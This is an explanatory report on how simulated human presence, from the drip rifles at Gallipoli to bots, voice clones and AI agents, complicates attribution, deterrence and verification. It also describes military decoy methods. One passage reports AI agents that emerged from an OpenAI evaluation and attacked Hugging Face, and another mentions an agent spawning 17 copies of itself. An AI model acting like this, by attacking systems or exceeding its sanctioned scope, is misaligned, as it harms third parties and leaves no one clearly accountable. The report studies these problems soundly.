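# Automated simulation of human presence and its effect on attribution, deterrence and verification

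## What is simulated human presence, and what does attribution mean?

Simulated human presence means signs of human activity that a device or program produces when no person is there or acting. A lamp on a timer in an empty house is one example. Armies have long used dummy guns and untended campfires for the same purpose, and software now does it with social media accounts, telephone calls and intrusions into computer networks. Attribution means determining whether a person or a machine performed an act, who was behind it, and who is responsible. Most attribution starts from assumptions that people rarely examine, such as that a voice on the telephone comes from a person speaking. Easy imitation weakens those assumptions. It may also weaken what governments base on them, such as the threats that discourage attacks and the checks they make on each other's compliance with treaties.

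### The drip rifles of Gallipoli

By late 1915 the British and French campaign on the Gallipoli peninsula, in Ottoman Turkey, had failed, and the British government decided to evacuate its troops. Those at Anzac, the beachhead held by the Australian and New Zealand Army Corps, and at neighbouring Suvla were to leave first. They had to leave by boat, at night, from beaches a few kilometres behind the front. In one sector at Anzac the opposing trenches were about fifteen yards apart.

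William Scurry, a lance corporal in an Australian battalion, worried about an Ottoman attack during the withdrawal and built a rifle that fired by itself. The Australian War Memorial's *Drip (or "pop off") rifle* explains the mechanism. Scurry set two kerosene tins one above the other, filled the top one with water, and tied the empty lower one to the trigger with string. The last man out punched small holes in the upper tin, and water trickled down until the lower tin was heavy enough to pull the trigger. In another version, a candle burned through a string that held the trigger back. According to a photograph caption at the Australian War Memorial, a soldier could set a drip rifle to fire 20 minutes after he left, and one brigade left six of them. An account in *Sir John Monash, Personal Files Book 11* (1916), the papers of an Australian brigade commander, puts the number at about 750 along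 the whole line. That figure needs some caution, because the same account includes a guess that the enemy may have lost 1,000 men to a mine under the Ottoman trenches, while an Ottoman officer later spoke of 60 or 70.

The rifles were one part of the deception. For weeks the troops had held "silent stunts", periods when they almost stopped firing, so that the Ottomans would get used to quiet trenches. Anzac Portal's *Evacuation from Gallipoli 1915* describes these stunts, and how men kept landing stores by day while others removed equipment by night. Soldiers also simulated a larger force themselves. In Gallipoli Association's *20 December 1915*, an Australian lieutenant recalls that each man of the rearguard covered ten to fifteen firing positions and moved between them out of order, to sound like a garrison. Another remembers three officers and 34 men "doing their best to sound like a whole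 battalion".

The deception worked on careful observers. Hans Kannengiesser, the German colonel who commanded the Ottoman troops opposite Suvla, was suspicious enough to ask his heavy artillery commander whether enemy fire had slackened. The commander showed him from his records that it had not. The Gallipoli Association's *18 December 1915* quotes Kannengiesser as saying that the rifle fire was also as usual, and that the enemy was digging so hard that they seemed to intend "a stubborn resistance". Some batteries had gone down to one gun or fallen silent. Otto Liman von Sanders, the German general who commanded the whole Ottoman army there, admits in his memoir, *Five Years in Turkey*, that a few artillery officers noticed this but did not think it worth reporting.

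Fog covered the coast on the last night, 19 to 20 December. Ottoman troops advanced after the mine exploded, met almost no fire, and found the beach empty. About 80,000 men had left Anzac and Suvla with about six casualties, although British generals had feared losing half the force.

It is hard to say how much the self-firing rifles contributed to this, but it was probably less than the legend has it. The Australian War Memorial's *Distinguished Conduct Medal* records that the officers who recommended Scurry for a medal claimed only that his device deceived the enemy about the actual time of leaving. Liman von Sanders thought the tents, which the British left standing, did more than anything else to hide the withdrawal. Nizamoğlu (2015), in *Türk Kaynaklarının İtilaf Devletleri Tarafından Çanakkale Cephesi'nin Tahliyesiyle İlgili Değerlendirmeleri*, a study of Turkish sources on the evacuation,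 offers a less flattering explanation, arguing that the Ottoman command would not risk a pursuit and preferred to let the enemy go. One Ottoman officer wrote afterwards that even when he and his colleagues guessed at a retreat, they pretended not to know and looked on. This explains the weak pursuit better than it explains Kannengiesser's question about the guns, which suggests he wanted to know what was happening. The low casualties are therefore not a pure measure of how well the deception worked.

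### Four inferences and a question of responsibility

A sentry who heard a shot from the Anzac line that night could draw four conclusions from it, and each could be wrong in a different way.

Presence is whether anyone is there. The drip rifles faked it completely, since the trench was empty. The 37 men imitating a battalion exaggerated a real presence, so a sentry who concluded that the enemy was still in the trench was right but greatly overestimated their number.

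Agency is whether a person or a machine performed the act. It is easy to confuse with presence, but a person can act without being present. Someone set off the mine deliberately, though nobody stood where it exploded, and a pilot can fly a drone from another country. The drip rifle involved neither human agency nor human presence when it fired, because water pulled the trigger and no one was in the trench.

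Identity is who was behind the act. At Gallipoli it was clear, because the position of the trench showed whose rifles they were. An online account or a telephone call usually has no known location that would identify who is behind it.

The Ottoman side wanted to know the enemy's intent, and misjudged it even when the signs were real. According to Nizamoğlu, observers saw ships and took them for a rotation of troops. Patrols saw red lights on the shore and thought another landing had begun. An Ottoman officer, Zeki Bey, told the Australian war historian Charles Bean that the mine convinced the Ottoman staff that the enemy was leaving, while their soldiers took it for a signal. Bean's notes survive in *Charles E W Bean, Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/234/1* (1919). Zeki Bey also recalled that his superiors wanted exact lists of what the enemy had abandoned, to learn whether it had left in a hurry.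 Ten thousand boxes of food and ammunition at one spot suggested haste, until someone found a written order that allowed for leaving food behind.

In this report, attribution covers agency, identity and responsibility. The usual scheme for cyberattacks is slightly different. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which one matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. An engineer who wants to block an intruder can often stop at identifying the machine, while a prosecutor needs to identify the person. "Machine" here means the computer the attack came from, normally with someone sitting at it. Whether anyone was at the keys is a separate question that AI has made practically important.

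All four inferences can be correct and still leave open who is responsible. According to the abstract of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, every kind of attribution involves some factual uncertainty, but naming the responsible party also takes legal, policy and political judgement. The soldiers leaving Suvla wired a gramophone to explode at the end of its record. Anyone it killed would have died with no enemy present, but an investigator could still have traced the device up a chain of command to one army. With AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that plan and take actions with little or no human direction, the chain may lead to more than one party. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of such programs, raises the question of whether to hold responsible the agent that carried out a request or the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer.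 When agents set one another off, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a solution to the attribution problem needs a reliable path, with due process along the way, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal, meaning a person or company that a court can reach. Even this may fail, because the principal can be a front for someone else. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs contain the name of a Claude model. Anthropic makes Claude, but the model may have been working for another firm, so its name hardly shows that Anthropic ordered the intrusion. A court cannot begin to assess negligence until it knows which AI acted and who sent it.

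Ordinary intuition is of limited help in attribution. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged stories about a human and an AI system. One told the other to make money, and the other decided on its own to hack banks. Participants assigned more causation and blame to whichever did the hacking, human or AI. If the public judges real incidents the same way, people may be content to blame the program while courts still look for a responsible person.

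### The devices and the programs

Six terms recur from here on.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | An object or signal that its maker wants an enemy to take for a real unit, weapon or headquarters | In civilian life, a dummy camera above a shop door |
| Bot | An online account that software runs | An account that posts a harbour's tide times each morning |
| AI agent | A program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with little or no human direction | An assistant that compares fares, picks a flight and pays for it |
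| Swarm | Many AI-run accounts or agents that coordinate while appearing independent | Forty glowing reviews of a new restaurant, each in its own style, all from the owner's software |
| Voice agent | An AI system that holds spoken conversations, usually by telephone | A clinic's night line that moves an appointment |
| Voice clone | Synthetic speech that imitates a particular person | An audiobook in the voice of an author who never read it aloud |

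Several of these need not deceive anyone. The tide account is harmless, and callers may well know that the clinic's line is a machine. The problem depends on what a listener or reader gets wrong. An undisclosed bot misleads people about agency. A swarm also misleads them about identity, since forty people seem to hold an opinion that one person paid for. A voice clone misleads listeners about identity directly, though it may not be able to answer a question unless it is joined to a voice agent.

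### What deterrence, signalling and verification need to know

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. It depends on knowing who carried out the attack and who was responsible for it, because a government that cannot identify its attacker has nobody to punish, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less to fear. Intent also matters, because few governments would respond to an accident as they would to a deliberate attack.

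Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The defender doesn't need to know who might attack, but deterrence depends on how many defenders the attacker believes are present and whether the attacker believes they are real. Defenders can therefore benefit from faking their presence, as the Anzac rearguard did on a small scale. A few dozen men could not have held their stretch of trench against a serious assault, so they relied on Ottoman officers expecting a full garrison. Zeki Bey told Bean that rushing an unknown position, full of wire and perhaps mines, would have been out of the question.

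In crisis signalling, governments in a confrontation use moves and messages to show each other what they would fight over and what they would accept. A government can hardly judge the intent behind a move before it knows whose move it was and whether anybody ordered it, so errors about identity and agency lead to errors about intent.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. It depends mainly on establishing presence, since an inspector has to know whether the units or activity at a site are what they seem and whether others are hidden elsewhere. Inspectors also need to establish identity when it is unclear whose site it is. They often don't need to establish motive, so verification is in one respect the least demanding of these tasks.

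### What has changed since 1915

Each drip rifle fired one shot, needed a soldier to set it, and helped for one night on one stretch of coast. Water was so scarce that Scurry's ration was a pint a day, and his experiments stopped until a friend gave him a quart. Armies have since adopted inflatable vehicles and transmitters that imitate a headquarters, but costs have fallen more steeply in software. Someone who has written a program that runs one plausible account can run a thousand from anywhere, for little more than the price of the computing. The size of a simulated presence has also become hard to define. *How to Count AIs* asks how anyone is to trace a result to particular humans when a single agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and passes work to several more.

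Simulated conversation is a larger break with the past. The rifles at Gallipoli could not answer a shout from fifteen yards away, and the lack of a reply might have raised suspicion. Asking a question and listening to the answer is an old test of whether a person is there. Current programs can pass it in writing and by voice, so an observer has to look for other evidence and decide how much weight to give a sign that a machine can produce.

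A rifle triggered by water dripping into a tin either fires or does not, whereas AI agents can do many things while their owners are not watching. They make purchases, send emails and run code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in an update on technical safeguards. If an agent causes harm, investigators must find out which system acted and on whose authority. Researchers have proposed verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for each running copy, and logs that an auditor can check. According to the update, it was too early to say whether these schemes would work at scale.

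*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that agents are not by nature more anonymous than people, but are hard to identify because different parties hold the evidence. The victim sees the traffic and the damage, while the company that supplies the model holds the session and account records. Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI, whose agents they were, and ask it to step in. OpenAI had meanwhile noticed anomalous activity inside one of its evaluations. Neither company had the whole story until the two investigations met. Even then, knowing whose agents they were did not establish intent in the ordinary sense, because the agents had come out of a test and a company can be answerable for an attack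 that nobody there wanted.

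## How much does a sign of human activity tell an observer who knows it can be faked?

If the Ottoman officers at Gallipoli had learned about the drip rifles a week before the evacuation, they still could not have ignored the firing from the Anzac trenches, because soldiers were doing most of it. But each shot would have been weaker evidence of a soldier, and the officers would have had to estimate how much weaker. Political scientists and economists have studied versions of this problem since about 1970, mostly in diplomacy and hiring.

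### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Snyder's survey of his work, *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals are what a government can send "on the cheap" about its intentions. Indices are evidence of how it will behave that is too costly to fake, or too much a part of its make-up to be faked. A promise to defend an ally is a signal. The range of a country's bombers is closer to an index, because the government can't extend it by making an announcement.

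Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, borrowed the terms "index" and "signal" for economics and distinguished them more sharply. An index is a visible characteristic that a person cannot alter, such as age, and a signal is one that a person can, such as education. By that definition there are few indices in war, because an army with enough money can imitate nearly anything. It is more useful to define an index as evidence that observers believe is hard to manipulate, which allows for their being wrong. Rifle fire was an index of riflemen until someone used a kerosene tin hung from the trigger to fire an unattended rifle. Engine heat, radio chatter and a familiar voice on the telephone were also good indices of a person's presence for a long time, and many people still treat them that way even though they have become cheaper to imitate.

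Snyder notes that scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. These terms match the older ones only approximately. An engine gives off heat whether or not its crew wants anyone to notice, whereas a government sends a costly signal on purpose, choosing an action too burdensome for a bluffer to copy.

### Why a bluffer might not copy the sign

To work out when a signal can be trusted, Spence modelled an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is. Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount of education, y, which costs Group I workers y and Group II workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

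A Group I worker who studies up to the threshold gets 2 − y*, and one who doesn't gets 1, so Group I workers won't study that much if y* is more than 1. A Group II worker who reaches the threshold gets 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's belief about education is correct. In general, a sign separates honest senders from bluffers when bluffers would lose more by faking it than they would gain from the bluff, and honest senders still find it worth sending.

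Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who really have the quality. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing. A fall in costs does not by itself stop the signal from working. If software cut the cost of education to a tenth for both groups, the same arithmetic would give a threshold between 10 and 20. The employer would have to ask for ten times as much education, but workers who have the quality would spend what they spent before, and the sorting would still work.

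If the software helped only Group I, a threshold would have to be above 10 to keep Group I out and below 2 to be worth Group II's while, which is impossible. Simulated presence is usually closer to this case. A program can easily invent ten thousand supporters, but it is much less help to an organiser who has to bring out ten thousand real ones. The difference was even greater at Gallipoli, where a drip rifle took almost no effort to set up and the only honest way to produce the same sound was to leave men in the trench.

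Written applications fall between these cases, because AI helps strong and weak applicants alike but helps the weak more. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which weaker applicants save more effort, so they start using AI for letters of a lower standard. Over some range, they can write a better letter with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes by hand. A slightly better letter therefore doesn't show that its writer is a stronger applicant. Strong applicants must either put in more effort to write a much better letter or send letters like everyone else's, an outcome economists call pooling.

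A sign that is easy to fake can still be reliable if the likely penalty for faking it is large enough. Biologists long held that honest signals between animals have to be costly to produce, but Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, explain that later models overturned this. Honest signals need not be costly, provided that cheating would be. A human bluffer's expected cost is the cost of making the fake plus the probability of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss. If a fake costs 1 to make and gains 10, and exposure afterwards would cost the bluffer 100, then a chance of exposure above 9 percent is enough to deter the bluff.

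Automated simulation lowers the cost of making a fake, and if nobody can establish who made it, the bluffer is also less likely to be exposed. In this example, a bluffer who can make the fake for nothing and has a one percent chance of exposure would go ahead for any gain above 1.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied this reasoning to governments and distinguished two ways to make a threat or commitment believable. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands by making a public threat that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's models, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal, because a bluffer would bear the expense or the punishment for nothing.

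*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) also describes installment costs, which a government pays later regardless of what the other side does. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a single NATO base. A government pays reducible costs at the outset and can offset them later if it carries out its threat.

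Simulation does not affect all costly signals equally. A sunk cost persuades only if the other side can see that somebody paid it, and an inflatable tank is meant to look like a real one that somebody paid for. Installment costs are easier to check because a real garrison needs food and fuel every week and a decoy needs neither, so an observer with enough time can look for the deliveries.

A tied-hands signal, such as a public threat, is credible because the leader who made it would suffer for backing down. Threats have always been easy to make, so automating them changes little as long as everyone knows who made them. But if the voice in a recording could be a clone, the leader can disown the threat and is not bound by it. Tied-hands signals therefore depend mostly on observers correctly judging who made them, while sunk-cost signals depend mostly on whether observers can tell that people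 are really present.

Quek also ran experiments on how people respond to these signals. When the cost was low, sunk, tied-hands and installment signals were no more credible than costless signals, and their credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. If officials react the same way, a sign's credibility might collapse at some point as it gets cheaper to fake, instead of fading gradually. That assumes officials know what the sign now costs to fake, and they are often wrong about this.

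Cheap talk can carry information. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threat can do so because it may cause a breach in relations that goes well beyond the issue in dispute, and a government that cares little about the issue would rather not risk that. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, notes that theorists have tended to dismiss meetings between leaders as cheap talk because leaders have incentives to mislead, while diplomats have insisted for years that often nothing can replace meeting a counterpart in person. The diplomats could be right if people in a room give away things they do not control, which would make a meeting partly a source of indices.

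### A position that may be empty

A made-up example shows how to calculate how far an observer's belief should fall after learning that signs of activity may be faked. A drone crew watching a position thinks there is a 0.5 probability that soldiers are in it. The crew knows from experience that 90% of manned positions give off heat and radio traffic, as do 10% of empty ones, for example because a stove was left burning. The enemy then starts putting decoys in its empty positions, which raises the rate for empty positions to 60%. The table applies these rates to 200 positions, half of them manned.

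| What the crew detects | 100 manned positions | 100 empty positions, no decoys in use | 100 empty positions, decoys in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and radio traffic | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Neither | 10 | 90 | 40 |

Before the decoys, 100 positions gave off heat and radio traffic and 90 of them were manned, so the crew could be 90 percent sure that any one of them was manned. With decoys in use, 150 positions give off heat and radio traffic but the same 90 are manned, so the crew can be only 60 percent sure.

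Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, gives the same result more compactly. After an observer sees a sign, the odds that the position is manned equal the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if the position is manned divided by its probability if the position is empty. Without decoys the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. With decoys the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2.

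The enemy could weaken the evidence this much with perfect decoys in a little over half of the empty positions, if stoves and similar sources still account for their one in ten. It could also overdo it, because decoys that transmit continuously in every empty position would bring the ratio down to 0.9, making a busy position slightly more likely to be empty than manned.

The absence of heat and radio traffic also becomes less informative. When the crew detected neither, it used to put the chance of soldiers at 0.1, and now it puts it at 0.2. Its average estimate over all 200 positions is 0.5 with or without decoys, so decoys cannot make a well-informed observer think that there are more soldiers overall. They only make manned and empty positions harder to tell apart. The crew's average estimate for an empty position rises from 0.18 to 0.44, while its average for a manned one falls from 0.82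 to 0.56. Both changes help an army that wants to hide its men from artillery. An army that wants to show its strength loses some credibility for its real positions, although some strategists argue that such doubt makes war less likely.

The observer's starting belief also matters. A crew that was already 95 percent sure of finding soldiers would become only about 97 percent sure after seeing the weakened sign, and might well regard it as confirmation. According to Snyder, Jervis's main finding about perception is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. This may be why the Anzac deception worked so well, since the Ottoman command only had to keep believing that the trenches were full.

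### Several signs from one source

An observer with weak evidence can collect more of it. Suppose the crew also looks for fresh vehicle tracks, and each of its three signs (heat, radio traffic and tracks) is three times as likely at a manned position as at an empty one. If the signs are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another any more likely once the crew knows whether the position is manned, the ratios multiply to 27 (3 × 3 × 3). Finding all three signs then raises even odds that the position is manned to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

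If a decoy kit produces all three signs together, an empty position shows either all of them or none. If manned positions also tend to show all three together, the second and third signs add nothing to the first, so the combined ratio is 3 and the probability that the position is manned is 0.75. A crew that multiplies the three ratios anyway will be 96 percent sure when it should be 75 percent sure. It is worse off than a crew with a single sensor because it wrongly believes the other signs have confirmed the first.

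Even a small share of complete fakes limits how much an observer can learn from extra signs. If the enemy has put a full kit in one empty position in ten, at least a tenth of empty positions will show every sign the kit can produce. The likelihood ratio for any combination of those signs therefore can't exceed 10, and an observer who starts at even odds can't raise the probability that a position is occupied above about 0.91. Going higher requires a sign the kit can't produce.

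Observers should therefore ask how many separate parties would have had to cooperate to fake their evidence. One British command controlled the rifle fire, the digging and the shelling that reassured Kannengiesser at Suvla. The few silent guns were the one sign it had not fully hidden. A prisoner taken that week might have been better evidence than all the firing, because he could have answered questions.

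Reports from the observer's own side may not be independent of each other either. Three analysts who reach the same conclusion from the same photograph give their commander one piece of evidence, and three newspapers that repeat one post also count as one.

### Believing fakes and doubting what is real

The drone crew can trust the signs too much or too little. If it has not heard about the decoys, it will still treat every sign as 90 percent reliable, and if it attacks wherever it sees heat and radio traffic, it will waste 60 strikes on empty ground, up from 10. If it has heard so much about decoys that it dismisses every sign, it will ignore 90 positions with soldiers in them.

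*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, separates the same two harms in public life. Deepfakes, which are media fabricated or altered with AI, lead people to believe something false, and the mere suspicion of deepfakes leads them to reject something true. The guilty can exploit that suspicion by calling real evidence fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. The harms need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a government that warns its citizens about fakes without giving them any way to recognise one makes them less likely to believe anything, including genuine recordings.

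A crew that knows the exact rate of fakes will still make many mistakes. Even if it correctly believes that each position showing signs has a 0.6 chance of being occupied, it must either attack all 150 or leave them all alone. Only a further sign that distinguishes the 90 occupied positions from the 60 fakes would reduce its mistakes.

### When observers adapt

The main reply to this argument is that faking is an old problem, and observers learn to discount signs that have become easy to fake and look for ones that are still hard to fake. Recent evidence from hiring supports this. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined an AI tool that helped people on Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work, write polished and tailored applications with less effort. Cover letters became less informative, and employers began to give them less weight within the six months that the study covers.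 They relied more on work histories, which a writing tool cannot improve. According to Vaccari, *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) also found that written applications had become less informative.

Vaccari's model shows why moving to other evidence can work. It adds a "hard signal" that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, in which strong applicants have a larger advantage than in writing. Long enough trials keep imitators out on their own, but employers have limited capacity and cannot supervise every applicant for a week. Some extra capacity can stop all applicants from looking the same and still leave some weak ones hidden among the strong. In some cases a higher minimum capacity makes employers less informed, because the company selling the AI tool responds by switching from strong customers to weak ones. That result depends on a seller who chooses which customers to serve,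 and it has no obvious counterpart when an army builds its own decoys.

Adaptation also creates a burden, which falls largely on honest people. In Spence's example, a higher education threshold makes the more productive Group II workers worse off and doesn't affect Group I workers. An applicant who wrote their own thoughtful letter now gets less credit for it and has to prove the same thing in some more demanding way.

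Hiring is a favourable case because, as Spence describes, employers later find out how good their recruits are. They adjust their beliefs and hire again until their beliefs match their experience, so an employer who trusts a worthless signal loses by it and eventually notices. Spence adds in a footnote that this correction fails when some kinds of applicant stay out of a market, because employers then get no data about them. Military deception can have the same effect, because an army that holds back from a trench it believes is full never finds out that the trench was empty.

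Readers who get no such feedback seem to adapt slowly, if at all. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) argues that generative AI makes written messages less credible as signs of effort, partly by making them easier to fake and harder for others to verify. Yet it finds that people still form overly positive impressions of those who write to them, despite the widespread use of AI. The paper dates from January 2025, and readers may have become warier since. But a person reading a friendly message rarely learns who or what wrote it and loses little by being wrong, so they have less to learn from than an employer does.

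To adapt, observers also need an independent source of evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns that the loss of cover letters could do more harm in labour markets that lack credible alternatives such as work histories. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* describes Sudan as a place where trust in institutions is limited, gatekeepers control much of the information and few people know much about AI. Someone there who doubts a recording of a commander may have nobody reliable to ask.

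Observers also need time to notice that a sign has become less reliable. Employers on Freelancer had months and many hires to notice that letters had changed. The drip rifles only had to work for one night. An officer listening from the opposite trench could have worked out the trick given a few more nights, but the troops would already have left the beach.

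## How do armies fake troops, headquarters and attacks, and how well does it work?

An Ottoman officer at Gallipoli watched the enemy through field glasses and listened for rifle fire, so a rifle that fired by itself could mislead him. A modern army searches with satellites, radar, receivers that locate radio transmitters, and drones with ordinary and thermal cameras, and it often checks one against another before firing a missile. Decoy builders have to work out which of these sensors the enemy will use, in what order, and what each would detect at a real position.

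### What a decoy has to reproduce

A weapon's shape is the cheapest feature to copy. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, two American air defence officers describe how Ukraine imitates its Patriot systems, the launchers and radars that defend it against ballistic missiles. Ukrainian units build the decoys from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. The officers call them "medium fidelity", meaning that someone watching through a reconnaissance drone at altitude cannot tell them from real systems. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with poor video, so decoys can be less realistic and still work.

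Thermal cameras can expose a wooden howitzer because it stays at the temperature of the field around it, while a real barrel is hot after firing. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) describes newer dummy guns with solar-powered barrel heaters, smoke launchers that imitate firing, and robotic platforms that move the guns.

A small object can look large on radar if it reflects enough of the beam back. Many Russian decoy drones carry Luneburg lenses, which send a radar beam back the way it came. Serhii Kuzan, a former adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the lenses make the drones resemble cruise missiles or other threats on radar (CEPA, 2025).

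Real units also talk on the radio and have a daily routine in which soldiers visit a launcher, refuel it and move it. Ukrainian teams stay near their Patriot decoys to reposition the fake radar and launchers and to tend them after a strike. A decoy that has to withstand days of observation therefore needs real people nearby, so the presence it simulates is partly real.

Fake signs of troops are most convincing in combination. In *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Turner Shaw, a US cavalry officer, describes an exercise in Alaska in which his troop left radios broadcasting in empty areas, put heated tents beside them and made false snowmobile trails. The opposing side detected the radio signals and sent a drone, which found heat and tracks. They took this as confirmation and occasionally launched attack drones at a tent kilometres from the nearest soldier. The heat and tracks were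 not independent confirmation of the signals, because the same troop had faked all three.

### Building a false command post

In 1944 the US Army sent a unit to Europe whose whole job was deception. *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how its roughly 1,000 soldiers, known as the Ghost Army, arrived with inflatable tanks, devices that imitated gun flashes, and loudspeakers that played the sound of engines and bridge-building. Their radio operators imitated the staffs of whole divisions. In March 1945 they simulated two divisions in one sector while the Ninth Army prepared to cross the Rhine in another. In the 1991 Gulf War, Task Force Troy, about 400 US marines, used mock radio traffic, small movements of tanks and guns, and artillery raids to pose as a division. CSIS credits them with holding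 Iraqi attention on a stretch of front that would normally require a division, but it offers no Iraqi testimony.

Armies today most often fake command posts, because an enemy that destroys one can paralyse the units under it. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) gives a method for faking them. Dolan is an intelligence trainer at the National Training Center in California, where American units practise against a regiment that plays the enemy. That regiment searches for targets much as Russian or Chinese forces would. Its receivers locate radio emissions, a drone inspects the spot, and artillery fires on it.

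To fake a post, a deceiver must first find out what a real one emits. The regiment in California has mapped the emissions of one of its own squadrons' posts. Besides voice radio, a post has vehicle computers that constantly send their location to a network. Soldiers commonly assume this signal is too weak to detect, but Dolan says they are wrong. Because a post stays in one place, an analyst can also classify it from these emissions.

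Next the deceiver has to produce the same emissions somewhere else. One way is to record the real traffic and replay it. CSIS recommends something similar, using libraries of signatures and small drones that repeat or imitate a headquarters' transmissions. But recorded traffic will eventually look odd if it stays the same while the battle changes. Dolan's method avoids this by relaying live traffic, so the rhythm of the transmissions is right. The real post transmits at low power to radios at the false one. A special cable turns these radios into a relay station, which rebroadcasts everything at higher power.

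Crews then add the vehicles, tents, antennas and power cables that a drone operator would expect to see, and can use broken equipment for these. They can heat a dummy generator by piping the towing vehicle's exhaust through it, and should cover both the generator and the vehicle with netting. Once the site is running, everyone leaves, and a small team operates the radios by wire from several hundred metres away.

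Meanwhile, the staff of the real command post have to make it harder to recognise. They can limit the use of vehicle computers to set times, connect by cable to antennas more than two miles away, and take down recognisable equipment when a drone appears. The deceiver can also defend the false post with anti-aircraft teams and patrols. This ties up troops, so an enemy who sees them may conclude that the post is real. If the enemy shells it without getting a closer look, the deceiver can use radar to trace the shells back to the guns.

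Deception takes coordination. In a Pacific exercise, Shaw's brigade built a false headquarters, which a specialist team found and prepared to jam. The real headquarters went unobserved, helped by misleading names on its wireless hotspots. But Shaw warns that a company commander who renames a hotspot "Brigade Main" without telling anyone could lead the enemy to the headquarters the brigade is trying to hide.

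### Evidence that decoys draw fire

In an exercise in Germany in early 2025, an American brigade put transmitters beside inflatable guns. Its commander, Colonel Josh Glonek, said that the opposing force detected the signals, confirmed the guns with a drone or a scout, and fired at them three times. *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (The War Zone, 2025) reports that the brigade had its radars waiting and "destroyed" the artillery with simulated return fire. In Finland, decoy observation posts used by Shaw's troop drew a good deal of Finnish artillery fire while the real ones stayed hidden. The US Army War College's online journal, War Room, reported around 2019 that false command-post emissions were particularly effective at confusing enemy targeting in a series of official wargames.

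These results all point the same way, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is. The exercise accounts come from officers on the side that did the deceiving. Nobody reports how often decoys failed, or what the same unit would have lost without them. The War Room article gives no numbers for the wargames, and Shaw says the Army has no formal process for measuring whether such tricks work.

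Dolan judges a deception by what the enemy does in response. CSIS wants exercises to record how often the other side redirects its reconnaissance, how its reserves move, and how long its analysts take to realise their mistake. Comparing losses among similar units with and without decoys would be more informative, but a wartime army can hardly run that experiment. Enemy fire on a decoy doesn't prove that the enemy thought it was real. A gunner with plenty of shells may fire at anything that might be a headquarters, so a decoy can work without convincing anyone.

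The war in Ukraine provides harder tests but less reliable reporting. According to a Modern War Institute article, Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The article concludes that decoys work. The claims were inflated, but decoys are only one of several possible explanations. A battery has several launchers and a radar, so officials may have counted damage to one component as a destroyed system, and they also had reasons to exaggerate.

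Ukraine also has reasons to hide what was hit. While its decoys are still useful, it does best to stay silent when Russia destroys one, so that Russia believes it hit a real launcher. When Ukraine loses a real launcher, it can claim the launcher was a decoy. An outside observer therefore needs evidence that neither side controls, such as wreckage in clear imagery or a record of which launchers later fired.

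The financial case for decoys is easier to check. Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* reports that, according to Colonel Yurii Ihnat, spokesman for the Ukrainian air force, a decoy with a metal frame and an engine so that it can drive costs between $10,000 and $25,000. A Russian Iskander ballistic missile costs up to $4 million. Even if only one decoy in twenty drew an Iskander, Ukraine would spend at most $500,000 on decoys for each missile wasted. At the same rate, Ukraine would lose money if Russia sent Shahed attack drones instead, which cost $50,000 to $70,000 each according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). Ihnat says money matters less than the fact that a missile fired at a dummy cannot hit a real launcher and its crew.

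### Decoys in the air

Russia also uses decoys in its attacks, sending armed Shahed drones together with smaller, cheaper ones such as the Gerbera, which costs $2,000 to $3,000 according to Frontliner.

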